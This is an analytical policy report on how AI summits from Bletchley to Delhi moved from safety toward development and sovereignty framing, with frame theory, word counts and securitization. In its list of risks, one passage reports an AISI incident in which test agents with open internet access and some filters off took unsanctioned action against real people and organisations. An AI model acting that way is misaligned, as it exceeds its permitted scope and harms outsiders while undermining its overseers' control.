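# From AI safety to AI sovereignty: how the framing changes which risks get governed

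## What does it mean to treat AI as a safety issue or as a sovereignty issue?

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of summit diplomacy in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI Safety Summit. Governments there talked mainly about the harm that might come from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. At later summits they have talked more about access, growth and national control. AI safety, as a policy goal, means reducing harm from AI systems, whoever owns them. AI sovereignty concerns who controls those systems and how far a country depends on foreign states and firms for them.

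Two events from the first half of 2026 show the difference between asking whether a model is dangerous and asking who could switch European systems off. The American company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined how well it could carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. In June the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), proposed a package of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI. "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told CNBC, as The Next Web reported in *Europe wants to make sure no one has a kill switch*. The worry came from a recent case in which the Trump administration sanctioned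 the top prosecutor of the International Criminal Court and Microsoft then cancelled the prosecutor's email account, according to Fortune (2026).

Whether a model is safe and who controls it are separate questions. A foreign government could withdraw a model overnight even if it had passed every test AISI can devise. A model trained and hosted at home may be just as good at breaking into a hospital's network as a foreign one.

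### Three frames for one technology

Researchers who study political communication call such a way of presenting an issue a frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to an audience. Frames typically define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news about foreign affairs. Reporters presented certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

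The same four functions separate three frames that governments use for AI.

| | Safety frame | Sovereignty frame | Development frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI systems cause serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of control | A country relies on foreign states or firms for AI it cannot do without | People and countries miss out on the benefits of AI |
| Cause | Developers release systems that nobody has tested well or can reliably control | A few dominant suppliers, foreign laws that reach across borders, weak industry at home | Too little computing power, data and skill; models that work badly in local languages |
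| Judgement | Those who build or release a harmful system are answerable for it, wherever they are | A country ought to make its own choices | Benefits that only a few enjoy are unfair |
| Remedy | Testing, standards and limits | Domestic capacity, more suppliers, legal control over data and infrastructure | Investment, wider access, training, multilingual data |

Official texts contain examples of both framings. For safety, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit, acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and calling for international cooperation (*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, 2025). For sovereignty, Virkkunen's speech on the June package covers all four functions of the frame (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*). Virkkunen says that Europe relies on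 non-EU providers for over 80% of its digital products, services and infrastructure (the problem) because of decades of "borrowing more than building" (the cause). She says that Europe should be able to make its own choices (the judgement) and that the new laws will help it do so (the remedy).

The Leaders' Declaration from the February 2026 summit in Delhi is the key text for the development frame. Its signatories held that "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity", but wrote little about why the benefits are not shared now. Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) points out that the word "power" appears in the declaration only inside "empowerment".

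Entman thought that what a text leaves out is as important as anything it contains. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the programmes were described by how many people would be saved, 72% chose the certain one, but only 22% did when the same programmes were described by how many would die. The effect may be weaker in a ministry, because the people in the experiment answered a single question, while a ministry has staff who can look up what a text leaves out. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

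Governments can use the same words about AI but frame it differently, so counting how often "safety" appears in a policy text doesn't reveal its frame. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped how words connect in official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. All three use words such as safety, risk and accountability, but with different policy reasoning behind them. Chinese policy, for instance, ties security to social stability, information control and technological self-reliance.

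The word "risk" can mislead in the same way. In *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), the European Commission calls for a shift from "a reactive focus on resilience and risk mitigation" to an assertive approach based on technological sovereignty. In context, the risks are mostly supply chain problems and foreign dependence, so the sentence is weak evidence that the Commission cares less about dangerous AI models.

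### Four senses of sovereignty

Sovereignty is an older and looser term than AI safety. Krasner (2001) separated four meanings of sovereignty in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, and Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) applied them to AI in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*.

A state has international legal sovereignty when other states recognize it as able to make agreements. Small states have used this status to act together on AI. Singapore and Rwanda wrote an *AI Playbook for Small States* under the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, and presented it at the United Nations in September 2024.

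Westphalian sovereignty means that no outside power exercises authority inside a state's territory. (Krasner's 2001 article calls it "Vattelian", after the jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because the principle had almost nothing to do with the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, but the older name has stuck.) The American CLOUD Act of 2018 is a clear AI-related challenge to this principle. It lets US authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad, which worries even allies, according to Chatham House, a British think tank. In a different example, from Yew and colleagues, OpenAI's model GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, a territory that South Korea regards as its own, as disputed with Japan, and this spurred Korean efforts to build national models. This is a somewhat loose use of the term, since a chatbot's answer gives OpenAI no authority over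 anyone in South Korea.

Domestic sovereignty covers how authority is organised within a state and how much control officials actually exercise. Either can be missing. Since 1998, Indigenous nations in Canada have disputed the federal government's claims to authority over their data, asserting their own rights of ownership, control, access and possession. Control is weak where a regulator has strong legal powers over AI but too few qualified staff to use them, a gap that *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) describes in a review of 72 works.

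The last of the four, interdependence sovereignty, is the ability to control the flow of goods, people, money and information across the border. South Korea's data protection authority exercised this kind of sovereignty by investigating the Chinese company DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data overseas without the required safeguards.

Krasner called sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". For example, the communist states of eastern Europe had full international recognition during the Cold War while the Soviet Union penetrated their domestic institutions. EU members used their legal sovereignty to sign treaties that set up a court above their own, voluntarily giving up some Westphalian sovereignty. An AI treaty with foreign inspectors would be a similar bargain. Krasner also thought it "historically myopic" to believe that sovereignty is only now eroding, because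 states have breached one another's autonomy throughout the modern era. A government that promises to regain control over its technology may therefore never have had that control.

### Freedom from outside rules, or the capacity to act

Much of what governments now mean by AI sovereignty is the ability to build technology, which none of Krasner's four senses of sovereignty covers. The European Commission's definition of technological sovereignty combines this capacity to act with freedom from outsiders' rules and pressure. It includes Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies, as well as its ability to reduce strategic dependencies and "resist foreign interference".

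Increasing a country's control over AI often reduces what it can do with AI, and vice versa. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of data localisation, a rule that data must stay in the country. Such a rule gives regulators more power, but it can also hold back innovation, limit research with foreign partners and create security weaknesses. India, by contrast, increased what it could do with AI by tying itself more closely to suppliers it does not control. According to Open Future, it gained chips, computing power and partnerships with American AI companies, and joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains.

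A state may also have full legal jurisdiction over a public service and still have no practicable way to change cloud provider without disrupting the service. According to Tran, engineers would have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace the systems that check identities and monitor faults, and rebuild any models they had adapted. Staff would also need retraining.

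Stanford HAI distinguishes "harder" sovereignty, in which every layer of the AI stack (energy, chips, data centres, cloud, models, data and applications) is domestic, from a "softer" version in which the government keeps some strategic control over its dependencies. Most countries cannot afford the harder version, and the softer one may give a false sense of security because vendors keep the leverage. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo drawing on a June 2026 workshop, suggests that most countries want something better called "AI agency", the ability to carry out choices in their own interest. A common middle course is managed interdependence, in which a government accepts foreign suppliers but maps its reliance on them, diversifies it and bargains over it. Companies add to the confusion by selling "sovereign" clouds and models, and Stanford HAI names the chipmaker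 Nvidia as a main promoter of the term.

Whether safety and sovereignty conflict depends largely on how policymakers define sovereignty. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the capability to govern important AI systems in line with national law and the public interest, with enough autonomy over data, computing power, model adaptation and "safety controls". By that definition, a country that cannot test a model for hazards is not fully sovereign. But if sovereignty means freedom from outside rules, a foreign safety inspection intrudes on it.

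### When a risk counts as governed

Governments can mention a risk without acting on it, so in this report "governed" refers to four steps. Governments name the risk in official texts. They give someone staff and money to deal with it. Someone measures it. Finally, rules bind those who could cause it, with consequences for breaking them.

Governments can name a risk, or even measure it, without making binding rules or funding a response. The Delhi declaration names perils in general terms and imposes no legal obligations, and the commitments that AI companies made alongside it are voluntary. The UK has backed its Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million, but the Stanford FSI memo found that many sovereign AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. AISI measures the cyber capabilities of frontier models, but its estimates don't require developers to do anything. In February 2026 it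 estimated that the length of cyber task these models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with the eight months it had estimated the previous November. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend.

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would go further on the risk of dependence. Public authorities would have to assess how much they rely on non-EU firms and assign their work to one of four sovereignty tiers. To win the most sensitive work, a provider would have to prove that it is under EU ownership and control and beyond the reach of foreign law. A binding rule can still be weak if nobody funds its enforcement, as Tran's understaffed regulators show. The four steps also measure official effort, which may not match whether a risk is growing or fading.

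Nine risks are worth following through these steps:

- Misuse for cyber or biological attack, in which people use a model to do harm they could not otherwise do, or to do it faster.
- Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. AISI had a partial example in its own laboratory. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a cyber test, and found that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as it disclosed in its *Incident Report*. AISI had given them open internet access and turned some safety filters off. The agents exceeded their instructions, which is half of the definition. Whether they were beyond correction is the other half.
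- Accidents in widely used models, where a fault that nobody intended reaches many users at once.
- Supply cut-off, when a foreign state or firm withdraws models, chips or cloud services. Allies arrived at the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, unsettled because Washington had just cut foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, according to Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (2026). The EU official Roberto Viola warned that such limits could harden Europe's stance, as Dinzeo (2026) reported in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*.
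- Foreign access to data, through laws such as the CLOUD Act or through surveillance.
- Exclusion of languages and peoples, when models work badly in a language or misrepresent those who speak it. Singapore's government developed the SEA-LION models partly in response, and they have outperformed leading corporate models on Indonesian languages.
- Surveillance and discrimination by a state at home, including biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Amnesty International criticised the Delhi summit for producing no enforceable measures against them.
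- Job loss, which in poorer economies includes the displacement of informal workers.
- Environmental cost. EU data centres used enough electricity in 2024 to power nearly 20 million households, and Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, expects their demand to more than double by 2030.

These risks differ in how much one government can do about them alone. A country can lower its exposure to a supply cut-off by building or buying alternatives. It has far less power over a model that helps attackers hack its hospitals if a company trained that model abroad and anyone can download it. Domestic surveillance is a different problem, because the state that claims sovereignty is also the source of the danger. Stanford HAI notes that earlier campaigns for internet and data sovereignty gave authoritarian governments language to justify censorship and surveillance.

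## How has the framing of international AI meetings changed since 2023?

The main series of international AI meetings consists of four summits. The UK held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with South Korea in May 2024. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Each produced a joint declaration, so readers can compare what governments were willing to endorse.

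### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government convened the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya, agreed to the resulting declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns that frontier AI could do serious harm, mainly if people misuse it deliberately or if developers fail to keep it aligned with human intent. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. The risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what these models could do. The signatories thought the matter urgent because AI was changing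 quickly and unpredictably while investment in it accelerated.

They also described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature" and resolved to deal with them together. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which each government would use to write its own safety policies. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which included testing. No government took on a legal duty. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in the text, once in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

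Development was on the agenda from the beginning. The signatories welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and linked AI to public services and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They also listed bias, privacy and fairness among the issues governments needed to address.

A smaller group went further on testing by backing a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China, which had agreed to the main declaration, did not join. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describe the result as an agreement that states would test next-generation models before companies deployed them.

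The UK also launched the world's first AI safety institute, according to a government statement to Parliament, and arranged for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. An official text named severe risks from frontier models, and Britain had staff to measure them, but no binding rules covered them.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, opened the second summit by proposing safety, innovation and inclusiveness as three values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). The leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), treats the three as "inter-related goals". Leaders promised to address "the broad range of risks" from AI without naming cyberattacks, biological weapons or problems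 of control. They also called for bridging divides in access to AI and digital technology, within and between countries.

Only ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, while 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The same ten countries had backed the safety-testing statement at Bletchley. China again did not sign. The leaders also agreed to connect their safety institutes in a network. Its members would share information about models' capabilities and risks and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", according to a UK government press release.

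The most specific promises came from companies. Sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life cycle and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

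The commitments come closer than anything else in the series to limiting what a company may build, but they were voluntary, and the companies were to define the thresholds themselves. By the time of the Delhi summit, several signatories still had not published the safety frameworks they had promised, and IAPS judged their openness to outside evaluation uneven.

### Paris, February 2025

France treated its summit partly as industrial policy. In a text reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2025), the French presidency called for a coalition of European companies that would make Europe an incubator for future "international artificial intelligence champions".

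Participants came from more than 100 countries. Their joint statement gives priority to access, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international coordination, and includes a warning about market concentration (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The participants noted that a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time, and welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. On safety, the participants praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only danger they described as a risk was the one AI poses to "information integrity".

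The Canadian list of signatories to the statement has 58 countries, including China and India, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the UK refused to sign. Singh and colleagues infer from Vice President JD Vance's speech that the US wanted the discussion to move towards AI's opportunities and believed heavy European regulation could hold back innovation. The British government complained that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not "go far enough" on AI's effects on national security. Within months both governments had removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

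### New Delhi, February 2026

India was the first country of the Global South to host the summit. Its stated goal was to shift the conversation towards "demonstrable impact", meaning AI that people use in fields such as farming, health care and education. According to Singh and colleagues, about 600,000 people attended, with delegations from over 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation, and Chen Jiachang, a vice minister, led the Chinese one.

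The declaration has seven sections, on subjects such as skills, science, energy efficiency and "democratizing AI resources". The section closest to safety is "Secure and Trusted AI", in which the signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems, of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that "enable innovation". India's working group on the subject had covered "Safe and Trusted AI". AI's consumption of energy and natural resources is the closest the text comes to a specific hazard.

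In Delhi, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away" and called for an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. But the Delhi declaration doesn't mention frontier AI, as IAPS pointed out.

The signatories "take note" of seven of the summit's products. In diplomatic language, this usually means acknowledging something without endorsing it. One of the seven was a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter.

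Far more endorsed the New Delhi declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries, while Brookings, an American think tank, counts 92 countries and organisations together. China, Russia and every member of the G7 endorsed it, including the two governments that had refused in Paris. Because the declaration commits its endorsers to so little, the wide support reflects India's diplomacy more than agreement on how to govern AI.

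#### What companies promised in Delhi

Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, among them Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* also names BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. The companies made two promises:

- They would publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help policymakers understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* gives the next summit as the deadline.
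- They would improve how they test models across languages, cultures and local uses.

IAPS called the Delhi commitments a retreat from Seoul, and on severe risks they were, since no company in Delhi promised to hold back a dangerous model. But they did not cancel the earlier commitments, and they included a promise on languages, a problem Seoul's had not addressed. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) welcomed that promise as the first of its kind and credited it to years of research and advocacy. The promise is as voluntary as the Seoul commitments, but for someone whose language a model handles badly, it may be worth more than a threshold for catastrophic risk.

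#### Kratsios's speech

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance has to be local because people's needs differ by place. In his view, a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also thought that regulation in the name of safety makes the use of AI for "tyrannical control" more likely.

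Kratsios objected to international bodies and to rules that focus on hypothetical harms, but not to all rules. He said the public would not trust AI without policies to safeguard its interests, and that the Trump administration wanted a national framework covering children, censorship, intellectual property and workers.

He then defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He said complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country because the AI stack is so complex, and that countries that waited until they could build everything themselves would fall behind. They should instead adopt the best available components now while their own companies developed alternatives. He said the best components were American, but would belong to the countries that adopted them.

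Several new programmes accompanied the argument. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a plan to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages, a new fund at the World Bank and loans from American agencies. A Tech Prosperity Corps, run by the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help governments use imported AI in public services. The list also includes an initiative on secure standards for AI agents, so some safety work remained, as a way to give customers confidence in the product.

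The speech reverses the usual sovereignty frame by presenting a foreign supplier as the way to become sovereign. The speaker's view that countries lose out by adopting AI too slowly belongs to the development frame. A buyer may own the data centre and keep its data at home, but owning the building doesn't guarantee access to the next model, chip shipment or software update. Four months after the speech, the US government showed that it could cut foreign customers off from American models.

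### Counting words in the four declarations

The table shows how the wording of the leaders' declarations changed, giving each term's uses per 1,000 words, with the actual number in brackets. The count covers the body of each text and leaves out titles, headings, lists of signatories and annexes. Plurals and hyphenated forms are included, so "risks" and "risk-based" both count as "risk", and "sovereign-" includes "sovereignty". Related words are not included, so "safe" does not count as "safety", "accessible" as "access" or "cybersecurity" as "security". Words in names count, including those in "AI Safety Summit" where it occurs in a sentence.

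| | Bletchley 2023 (1,135 words) | Seoul 2024 (682 words) | Paris 2025 (796 words) | New Delhi 2026 (891 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 15.9 (18) | 5.9 (4) | 1.3 (1) | 0 (0) |
| safety | 10.6 (12) | 11.7 (8) | 5.0 (4) | 0 (0) |
| security | 0.9 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 2.2 (2) |
| sovereign- | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1.1 (1) |
| access | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 6.7 (6) |
| voluntary | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 1.3 (1) | 11.2 (10) |

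Use of the word "risk" had already fallen by almost two thirds in the Seoul text, eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House. Use of "safety" held up there, partly because the leaders were referring to things with the word in their names, such as safety institutes. In the Paris text, two of the four uses of "safety" are in a single sentence praising the earlier summits. The Delhi text contains neither word, nor the related words "safe" and "harm".

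Because the declarations are short, a single sentence can change the word counts substantially, and some of the counts are misleading. The Bletchley declaration uses "security" only once, in "food security". The Delhi declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, but the earlier declarations were not binding either. Bletchley's allowed the same freedom with the phrase "as appropriate".

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft of the Delhi text that EU officials circulated on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final version. It already omits the words "risk" and "safety" and includes the phrase about national sovereignty. Negotiators had therefore settled the wording before the summit began, and Kratsios's speech ten days later cannot have changed it, though American diplomats may have pressed for the same things earlier.

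### Is "from safety to sovereignty" the right description?

"From safety to development" describes the declarations more accurately than "from safety to sovereignty". The Delhi text is mostly about access, skills, affordability and adoption. The word "adoption" appears six times in it and never in the Bletchley Declaration. The Delhi text mentions sovereignty once, where the signatories promise to work on a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". This is a long-standing diplomatic assurance that countries will not interfere in each other's affairs, and has nothing to do with who owns chips or cloud infrastructure. The Bletchley Declaration includes a similar reservation, twice allowing for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

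Sovereignty was much more prominent in what individual governments said and did. Kratsios used "sovereign" or "sovereignty" nine times in one speech. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made national sovereignty one of the pillars of his vision for AI and said that data belongs to those who generate it. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, congratulated India on the "deliberate sovereign choice" to develop small language models that run on smartphones. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written by the think tank Chatham House as the summit got under way, described an exhibition of government-backed models trained on Indian data and hosted on an Indian cloud.

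Investment and agreements followed the same pattern. India announced that it would expand its sovereign computing capacity to 100,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. The summit also drew more than $200 billion in investment announcements. The United States and India signed an "AI Opportunity Partnership" (Boston Global Forum, *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*) and pledged an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship". India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group whose members include Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel. Fortune (2026) interpreted this as a sign of warmer relations with the United States after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil.

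These governments meant different things by "sovereignty". According to IAPS, India meant the ability to build AI at home, France meant independence from concentrated technological power, and the United States meant adoption of American technology under local control. That may be one reason the declaration barely mentions sovereignty. France and the United States could both sign a sentence about affordable access, but they could hardly have agreed on one about dependence on American companies.

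The evidence for a growing focus on sovereignty is weaker than the evidence for a declining focus on safety. It comes from speeches, deals and observers' accounts of a single summit. Speeches are not comparable with negotiated texts, because a leader speaks for only one country and can be as blunt as they like. Even so, governments in Delhi were putting money into sovereignty, while the declaration included no funding for safety.

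Singh and colleagues give a more favourable account of what happened to safety. They say the discussion "gradually matured" from existential threats towards making AI trustworthy, secure and reliable, and that India broadened the subject to include security. This is partly right, since unreliable diagnostic software in a hospital is a safety problem whatever anyone calls it. But the declaration offers little evidence of a broader agenda. It mentions security only twice, and one of those mentions is only about "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects". It also drops cyberattacks and loss of control, which a broader agenda would have kept while adding other risks.

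Outside the summit declarations, scientists continued to produce the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bengio's work for Bletchley, and warned that evidence of severe risks was increasing. The United States did not back the report, according to Chatham House. At the Delhi summit, heads of government stopped putting their names to such warnings.

### Meetings outside the series

The summits have no permanent secretariat or fixed membership, and governments also discuss AI elsewhere, including at the G7, which met at Evian in June 2026, just after the American cut-off. The United Nations has tried to include every country. In the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, member states committed to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Participants at the Paris summit reaffirmed both commitments.

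On the same day that Kratsios rejected global governance, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced in Delhi that the 40-member panel had been formed, according to an AFP report carried by TheNigeriaLawyer. Chatham House hoped that bodies led by scientists would take some of the politics out of the subject and win trust across rival blocs. Kratsios had already singled out the Global Dialogue for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

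The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026 with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), making it more widely representative than any of the four summits. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet. He asked governments to recognise the threats of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions. Governments and propagandists cause these harms, which do not fit neatly into an account of sovereignty replacing safety. Rösti also wanted developing countries to take part in AI, so his speech partly used the development frame.

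China proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, at its World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025. Chinese officials describe AI as a "public good" that should benefit developing countries, and they support governing it multilaterally. In Delhi, Chen promoted the next Shanghai conference but didn't mention the proposed organisation. IAPS found the Chinese delegation smaller and quieter than in Paris, where China had launched an AI safety and development association. IAPS suggested that the Chinese New Year holiday might be part of the reason.

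China's proposal and Kratsios's programmes both appeal to countries that fear being left out of AI. China offers them membership in a new organisation, and the United States offers them equipment and credit. Countries can accept either offer without agreeing on what frontier models might do.

### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The theme for Geneva is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications, in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), gives two priorities: AI as "a driver for prosperity and progress for all" and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

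The word "safe" is back, but it now refers to the use of AI rather than its development. At Bletchley the British government was concerned with the safe development of frontier models, which mainly involves the few companies that build them. Safe use also involves the hospitals, offices and individuals who work with AI. The organisers say they want to keep the agenda open enough to respond to new developments, so frontier risks could still be added. A series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" will let governments, businesses, researchers and civil society argue for the subjects they want included.

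Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the European particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will coordinate the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and rules out letting sponsors influence the agenda. Rösti's department leads the government's work. Two days after his speech at the Global Dialogue, he said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

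Some Swiss politicians want more from the Geneva AI summit. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wrote on 25 November 2026 that it must not end with just a group photo. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026) called for an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy, large banks, and chemical and biological hazards. He also wanted independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. He proposed that a Swiss institute that now tests cybersecurity also examine AI models, and that Geneva become the place where governments negotiate rules for the most dangerous systems, as Basel is for banking.

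Andrey's proposal combines this safety agenda with a national one. Switzerland would contribute its open-source language model, Apertus, and its Alps supercomputer to a shared research centre modelled on CERN. Members of all parliamentary groups have submitted a motion calling for greater ambition and matching funding. After some hesitation, the Federal Council has recommended that parliament accept it.

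## How can a framing decide which risks governments take up?

Governments don't have time to deal with every problem, and the way officials describe a technology affects which of its problems they work on. Scholars of international relations study this as securitization, in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. Political scientists study it as agenda-setting, the process by which some issues receive official attention and others do not. Both groups developed their theories on older subjects such as war, migration and nuclear power, so the theories need some adjustment to fit AI.

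### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security* (1998). Traditional specialists had kept security studies to war and the military, while their critics wanted to add economic, social and environmental problems. Wæver worried that the additions would never stop and would end up covering the whole of politics. The book's answer was that security is a way of handling an issue, and people can apply it to any subject. It works in five steps:

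1. A securitizing actor makes a claim. This is usually somebody whose position gives the claim weight, such as a minister or a general. In Europe in June 2026 it was Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission, with her warning about a "kill switch".
2. The actor names a referent object, the thing that is supposedly in danger and deserves protection. Virkkunen's was Europe's ability to make its own choices.
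3. The actor says what the threat is and describes it as urgent and existential. For Virkkunen it was a foreign power that could turn European systems off.
4. An audience accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the actor has only made a "securitizing move". The audience for the Commission's package includes the European Parliament and the member states.
5. The authorities take exceptional measures that people would not normally tolerate. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, gives the examples of detention without trial in response to Islamist terrorism and confinement at home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

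The number of victims does not determine whether an issue goes through these steps. Deogin imagines a country that builds a coal power plant near a border, and its smoke kills ten of the neighbour's citizens a year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant. But if the same country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a real possibility.

By the 1998 definition, the Commission has made a securitizing move but has not securitized anything. Securitization "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept*, 2025), but the Commission's proposals are going through the ordinary legislative process, in which politicians can amend or reject them. Much of what governments do for AI sovereignty is milder than securitization, with officials using the language of survival to win support for subsidies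 and procurement rules.

### Who has to be convinced

The 1998 book has little on how to tell when an audience has accepted a claim, and Wæver later agreed that the term "audience" needed a better definition. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) review attempts to define it in *'Securitization' revisited*. They separate moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to persuade the public of the case for invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. Parliament was the "enabling audience", their term for the audience whose consent lets an authority act.

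Leaders at an AI summit, such as the one at Bletchley, can convince one another that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, but only national parliaments can pass laws and approve funding. A parliament answers to the voters of one country, so an official who asks it for funds has a reason to talk about that country's security and prosperity, even if the danger is to everyone.

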